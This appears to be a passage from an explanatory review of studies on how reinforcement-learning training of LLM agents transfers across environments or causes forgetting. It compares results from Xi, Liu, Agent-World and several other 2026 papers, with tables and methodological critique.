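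The order of the tasks mattered less. Training on easy tasks first beat the reverse order in nine of the ten combinations of model and environment, by an average of 1.9 points over all ten. In Xi and colleagues' table, easy-then-hard was the best of the five training plans in only five of the ten combinations, although they say it gave the best results in most cases. Its average lead over a random mixture of easy and hard tasks was 0.6 points, and the random mixture did better with both models on SearchQA. Differences this small could easily come from luck in a single training run.

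### One environment for training and four for testing

For the main test of transfer, Xi and colleagues trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. The table gives the 7B model's scores, with bold marking those from the environment it was trained in.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
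| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Agents based on the 7B model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in the held-out environments. For the 3B model, the average gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Across the two models, 28 of the 40 held-out scores rose, but the average gain was more than ten times as large in the training environment.

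About 62% of the 7B model's total held-out improvement came from tests in BabyAI, where scores rose after every kind of training. Without those tests, the already small average gain falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. Xi and colleagues think skills transfer easily to BabyAI because it requires little background knowledge.

Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's average held-out score by 5.9 points but lowered its ALFWorld score by 9.8. *CFA* (2026) describes the same problem in models trained by reinforcement learning in a single domain, where test-suite averages hid the collapse of individual abilities. It proposes reporting a worst-k curve, which tracks results on the k held-out benchmarks where scores fell most. For the SearchQA agent, the curve would start with the 9.8-point loss.

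### Mismatched actions and feedback

Training on SearchQA transferred successfully to WebShop, plausibly because both involve searching. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the customer's entire request into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item.

The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and none of the other four environments does. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and could no longer choose valid actions without one. That may be true of the 7B model, but the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. When the 7B model trained on SearchQA after BabyAI, its WebShop score recovered to 33.7.

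Feedback also differs between environments. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives an agent no hint about what went wrong. This may be why other kinds of training transferred poorly to ALFWorld. The 7B model's ALFWorld score fell by an average of 1.4 points across the four other kinds of training.

*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports a related failure with another training method, in which a student model makes its own attempts and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives each word. Students trained in ALFWorld got worse at the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. The paper attributes this mainly to habits copied from the teacher, such as a way of obtaining information that suits ALFWorld. It proposes measuring how reinforcement learning changed the teacher's preference for each word, and using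 the difference to keep general skills while discarding these habits.

### Training in sequence and forgetting

Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The second stage of training lowered the score in the first environment by only 2.0 points on average. The largest loss was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

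Experience in one environment survived later training fairly well, but it did not usually help the agent master the next one. The agent with earlier training scored higher than an agent trained only in the second environment in just five of the 20 pairs, and its average was 2.3 points lower. In BabyAI, an agent that had already trained in ALFWorld reached 75.6, compared with 88.8 for one trained only in BabyAI. These detailed results don't support the paper's claim that the agent with earlier training did at least as well.

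The order of the two stages also affected the agent's scores in the three environments it had never trained in. When it trained on BabyAI before SearchQA, it scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10.0 higher on ALFWorld than with the reverse order, but 10.7 lower on WebShop. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI works as an easy first stage because its feedback is more detailed.

Their other pairs give this idea some support. WebShop and BabyAI award partial credit, while the other three environments score only success or failure. In five of the six pairs that combine one of each kind, starting with the partial-credit environment led to a higher average in the three unseen environments. The mean advantage over all six was 3.8 points, but one pair accounts for much of this. When the agent trained in ALFWorld and then WebShop, its BabyAI score dropped to 49.7, compared with 76.3 for the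 opposite order. Without that pair, the mean advantage is 2.1 points.

Forgetting can occur even without a change of environment. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied reasoning models that trained on a fixed set of problems in random order. Once a model solves a problem every time, every attempt at it has zero advantage, so the problem effectively drops out of training. Later updates can then overwrite the skill. The model's progress thus creates a hidden curriculum. Training on the same successful attempts in their original order caused more forgetting than training on them in shuffled order. The researchers tested replaying old successes as a remedy.

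*ACLArena* (2026) attributes uneven transfer and forgetting between environments to the direction in which training on each task moves the model's weights. These directions only partly agree, so an update that helps with one task may help, harm or barely affect another.

### A second study with mostly falling scores

Liu and colleagues mainly study how to keep a model from losing skills during training. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments. Two, WebShop and ALFWorld, also appear in the first study. The others are Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory.

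The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore started from two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. They made the first by giving the model 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the second by training it to imitate recorded attempts from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, a stage they call warm-up. They then trained each checkpoint in one environment for 150 steps and repeated every experiment three times. The table gives success rates in per cent, with held-in results in bold.

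| Starting point | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| Second checkpoint | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
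| | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Held-in scores rose by 36 points on average, but 16 of the 18 held-out scores fell, and the average change was −6.1 points.

Some of this decline is forgetting rather than failed transfer. The first checkpoint had learned to use WebShop just before the experiment, so its fall from 34.4% to 15.2% after ALFWorld training mostly shows that a recently learned skill was fragile. However, seven of the 18 results are for environments the checkpoint had not been trained in. Five of those seven also fell, with an average change of −4.3 points, so the loss of recent training can't explain all of the decline.

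### Richer observations and longer plans

Some training environments did less harm than others, which Liu and colleagues link to two properties. State information richness is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measure by the average number of characters in an observation. Planning complexity is how long a chain of actions the task requires, which they measure by the average number of steps in an attempt. The last column of the table shows the average held-out change from the second checkpoint.

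| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Training in the two environments with long observations and long attempts did the least harm to other skills. Realism didn't seem to matter, since training on abstract Sokoban puzzles preserved other skills better than training on ALFWorld's lifelike chores. But four environments are very few to test two explanations, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. Their measure of planning also counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it partly reflects how often the model fails.

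Training in SciWorld may also have done little harm because the agent learned little there. Longer training raised its held-in gain from 20.2 to 41.8 points and its average held-out loss from 2.2 to 4.0. With longer training in Sokoban, the held-out loss reached 4.7 points, the same as for WebShop, although the held-in gain in Sokoban was more than twice as large.

To test the first property directly, they added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, the agent might read about a rusty pan near the sink. In WebShop it saw extra advertisements, and in Sokoban it saw objects outside the room. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same. The next table shows how much the distractions raised the total held-out score compared with ordinary training.

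| Trained in | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +19.9% | +7.0% |
| WebShop | +22.0% | +33.4% |
| Sokoban | +29.6% | +5.7% |

(The figures for the first checkpoint follow from the success rates in the paper. The percentages it prints for that checkpoint are higher and don't match those rates.)

These are relative changes to low scores. In absolute terms, the distractions added 2.8 points on average, which made up for about two-fifths of the loss from ordinary training. Only one of the 15 held-out scores ended up above its starting value.

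The experiment is good evidence that cluttered observations make training less harmful, but weaker evidence about richness in general, because all the added text was useless. An agent that learns to ignore advertisements may not have learned to use more relevant information.

Warm-up also affected how well the agent retained skills after training in another environment. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without warm-up but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The pattern was reversed for Sokoban, which the warm-up data did not include. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score barely changed without warm-up (12.5% to 12.8%) but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. Imitating examples from an environment therefore seems to help the agent retain skills there but somewhat reduce its retention of skills elsewhere, although Sokoban is the only environment in the comparison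 that was missing from the warm-up data.

Having the model reason before each action usually helped as well. After ALFWorld training from the second checkpoint, the agent solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% when trained and tested without it.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies share two environments, so some of their results are directly comparable. Each cell gives the held-out score before and after training.

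| Training and test | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama, first checkpoint | Llama, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, then WebShop test | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop, then ALFWorld test | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

Even with the same pair of environments, the sign differs, so the choice of environments can't be the whole explanation.

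The different starting points probably explain part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues compared each trained agent with a model that had no special training in any of the five environments. Liu and colleagues started from models that had already been trained in some of the test environments, so their scores there had further to fall. If they had used the original Llama model as the baseline, a WebShop score of 15.2% would have looked like a large gain, but that gain would have come from the 20 steps of WebShop training.

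The same training data can also help a model from one family and harm a model from another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on identical mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Those were not agent tasks.

Scoring and prompts also differ. The Qwen study gives partial credit in WebShop, while the Llama study counts only full successes. Scores fell in the Llama study even though all four of its environments list the valid actions, so negative transfer can happen without a change from listed to unlisted actions.

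Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters in text simulators with simple actions. A much larger model may already be able to search a shop or plan a route, so training might change it less. But companies train their best models for far longer and in many more environments, which could produce broader skills or more forgetting. Neither study includes images or creative work, and SciWorld's experiments are much simpler than the research tasks in AstaBench.

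### Training on almost 2,000 environments

An agent that trains in many environments has less opportunity to rely on the quirks of one. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments, each with a database and a set of tools. They started from real tool specifications and product documents. One agent then collected matching data from the web, and another wrote and tested the tools. A model generated tasks whose answers could be checked with a program or rubric. The team kept a task only if a test agent succeeded in at least two of five attempts.

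Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were first trained to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, then trained on 5,000 tasks with reinforcement learning. On four groups of test tasks, the 8B model's average score rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. Most of the increase came from the first 500 environments.

This curve doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The starting point is the untrained Qwen3-8B, so the gain also includes what the model learned by imitating a stronger one. Half of the average gain comes from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

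The 23 benchmarks in the study vary widely in how closely they resemble the training tasks. The three main ones, MCP-Mark, BFCL V4 and τ²-bench, all test tool calling, and MCP-Mark uses the same standard for connecting tools as many of the training environments. All three are held-out benchmarks, but they test much the same skill that the agents were trained on.

Dong and colleagues report an average of 61.8% for their 8B model on τ²-bench. This matches the mean of its retail and telecom scores and excludes its airline score, which was the lowest. Including all three, as the averages for most other models do, gives 54.6%, still about twice the untrained model's 26.2%.

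The researchers also tested on benchmarks less similar to the training tasks, and report gains in software repair and web research and no loss in mathematics. On Claw-Eval, a test of general assistants, the score rose from 25.6% to 30.5%. The trained 8B model also beat the untrained one on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but it solved only 6.5% of them. The gains therefore seem to extend beyond tool calling but to be smaller outside it.

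A rival team's attempt to reproduce the method gave mixed results. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of the 8B model on 3,000 examples because the original code was not available. It beat the untrained model on three of four benchmarks, including Claw-Eval (20.5% against 14.4%), but scored lower on τ²-bench (9.3% against 11.5%). The reproduction used far less training data and a harder version of τ²-bench, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that the large τ²-bench gain depends on details of the training or the test.

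Yu and colleagues propose a curriculum based on how many services a task involves. The agent starts with one service, moves on to two in the same line of business, then to three or more, then to several lines of business, and finally to tasks that also require questioning a user. In a later stage, it might book a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. With 2,954 training examples, the curriculum raised Qwen3-8B's score from 1.7% to 10.8% on a shopping benchmark and from 7.0% to 14.0% on VitaBench, which tests coordinated services. They report benefits from the staged order over mixed training. The benchmarks come from other developers but also mostly involve ordering, booking and other services.

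Training on one kind of environment can also transfer to others when the model's job is to predict rather than act. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how a command line would respond to each command. Its predictions improved by 14.2 points for the command line, and by 11.8 for web search, 11.5 for software repair and 5.0 for tool calls, none of which it had trained on. Relative to the gain in the training environment, these gains are much larger than those of the agents above. The experiment doesn't address whether a better predictor also makes a better agent.

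### Curricula that follow the agent's weaknesses

A fixed order from easy to hard assumes that developers know what an agent will find difficult. Dong and colleagues let the agent's failures decide instead. After the first round of training, their system does the following:

1. It generates new tasks in a sample of environments and has the agent attempt them.
2. A second agent reads the failed attempts, identifies the weakest environments and describes what went wrong.
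3. The system creates new tasks that target those weaknesses.
4. The agent trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

The table shows how two rounds affected the held-out benchmark scores of the paper's own 14B model and of EnvScaler-8B, another team's model. It omits τ²-bench because the scores in the paper's text differ from those in its table.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
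|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World-14B | BFCL V4 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| | MCP-Mark (databases) | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| EnvScaler-8B | BFCL V4 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| | MCP-Mark (databases) | 9.5 | 13.9 | 15.1 |

Every score rose in both rounds, and the method also worked on a model that had not trained in these environments before. But the MCP-Mark scores are consistent with a set of only 21 tasks, in which case a gain of 8.6 points would amount to about two tasks. No control group received the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen tasks, so the gains could come from more training rather than from the choice of tasks.

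*Tool-R0* (2026) goes further by starting without any human-written training tasks. The system generates its own tool-calling problems, aimed at whatever the model currently finds difficult. On five tool-calling benchmarks, it did better than models trained on curated data, the best of which averaged 46.1%. Of the training sets the researchers compared, the generated tasks were the most similar to the test questions, although the system had never seen the tests. This similarity may explain why the curriculum worked. It also means that the tests were closer to the Tool-R0 agent's training data than to its rivals', so the result is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

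Training and test are most similar when the curriculum is built from the test environment itself. *GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extracts an environment's rules, such as an airline's refund policy, and combines them into increasingly hard tasks. Training on these tasks raised a 30B model's score on τ²-bench from 59% to 89% when Claude Opus 4.5 proposed them, and to 76% when a weaker open model did. Such a curriculum could be very valuable to the airline, but the gain is held-in, meaning that it was measured in the same environment the training tasks came from.

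### Training an agent to learn from its own notes

The methods so far train an agent to do tasks. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains it to get better at learning from experience, a skill that could in principle help in any environment. The agent works through a sequence of tasks in one environment and rewrites a short note to itself after each task.

One training environment is a game in which the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The agent has four buttons for up, down, left and right, but isn't told which is which, and the assignment changes with each new environment. An agent that works out the buttons on the first map and writes them down can use its notes on the next three.

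Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward each task separately, so a useful note would earn nothing. Here, the credit for the agent's attempt at task j in a sequence of S tasks is the average reward from that task onwards:

credit(j) = (rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S) / (S − j + 1)

Suppose the agent fails the first of four tasks but learns what the buttons do and succeeds at the other three. The first attempt still gets a credit of 0.75. The note that follows it gets credit for the later successes in a similar way.

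Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first map of a sequence and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gap between the two maps grew from 10 to 31 percentage points, so the agent had become better at using its notes as well as at playing the game.

Chen and colleagues then tested the same agent in two domains it had never seen, and its scores rose in both. The first, a game about combining elements by unknown recipes, looks different from the frozen lake but rewards the same strategy of discovering hidden rules and writing them down. The second, a simulated command line, is further from the training. The agent did no better on later command-line tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks in a sequence were mostly unrelated. Its higher overall score there therefore did not come from carrying lessons from task to task. The researchers suggest that the training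 may have taught it to use information better within a single task, but they say the cause needs more investigation.

After training on three kinds of simulated science and engineering problems, such as inferring an equation from data, a 27B model roughly matched the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max running at low reasoning effort. The tests used harder settings and longer sequences than the training did, but the same three kinds of problem, so they aren't evidence of generalisation to new domains.

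*LatentGym* (2026) tests a similar idea with a more systematic design. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of tasks from three environments and tested it on a fourth, leaving out each environment in turn. Total reward rose in all four held-out environments, by an average of 14% over the untrained model. The largest gains were in Hangman (21%) and a number-guessing game (20%), both of which reward an agent for using each answer to narrow down the next guess.
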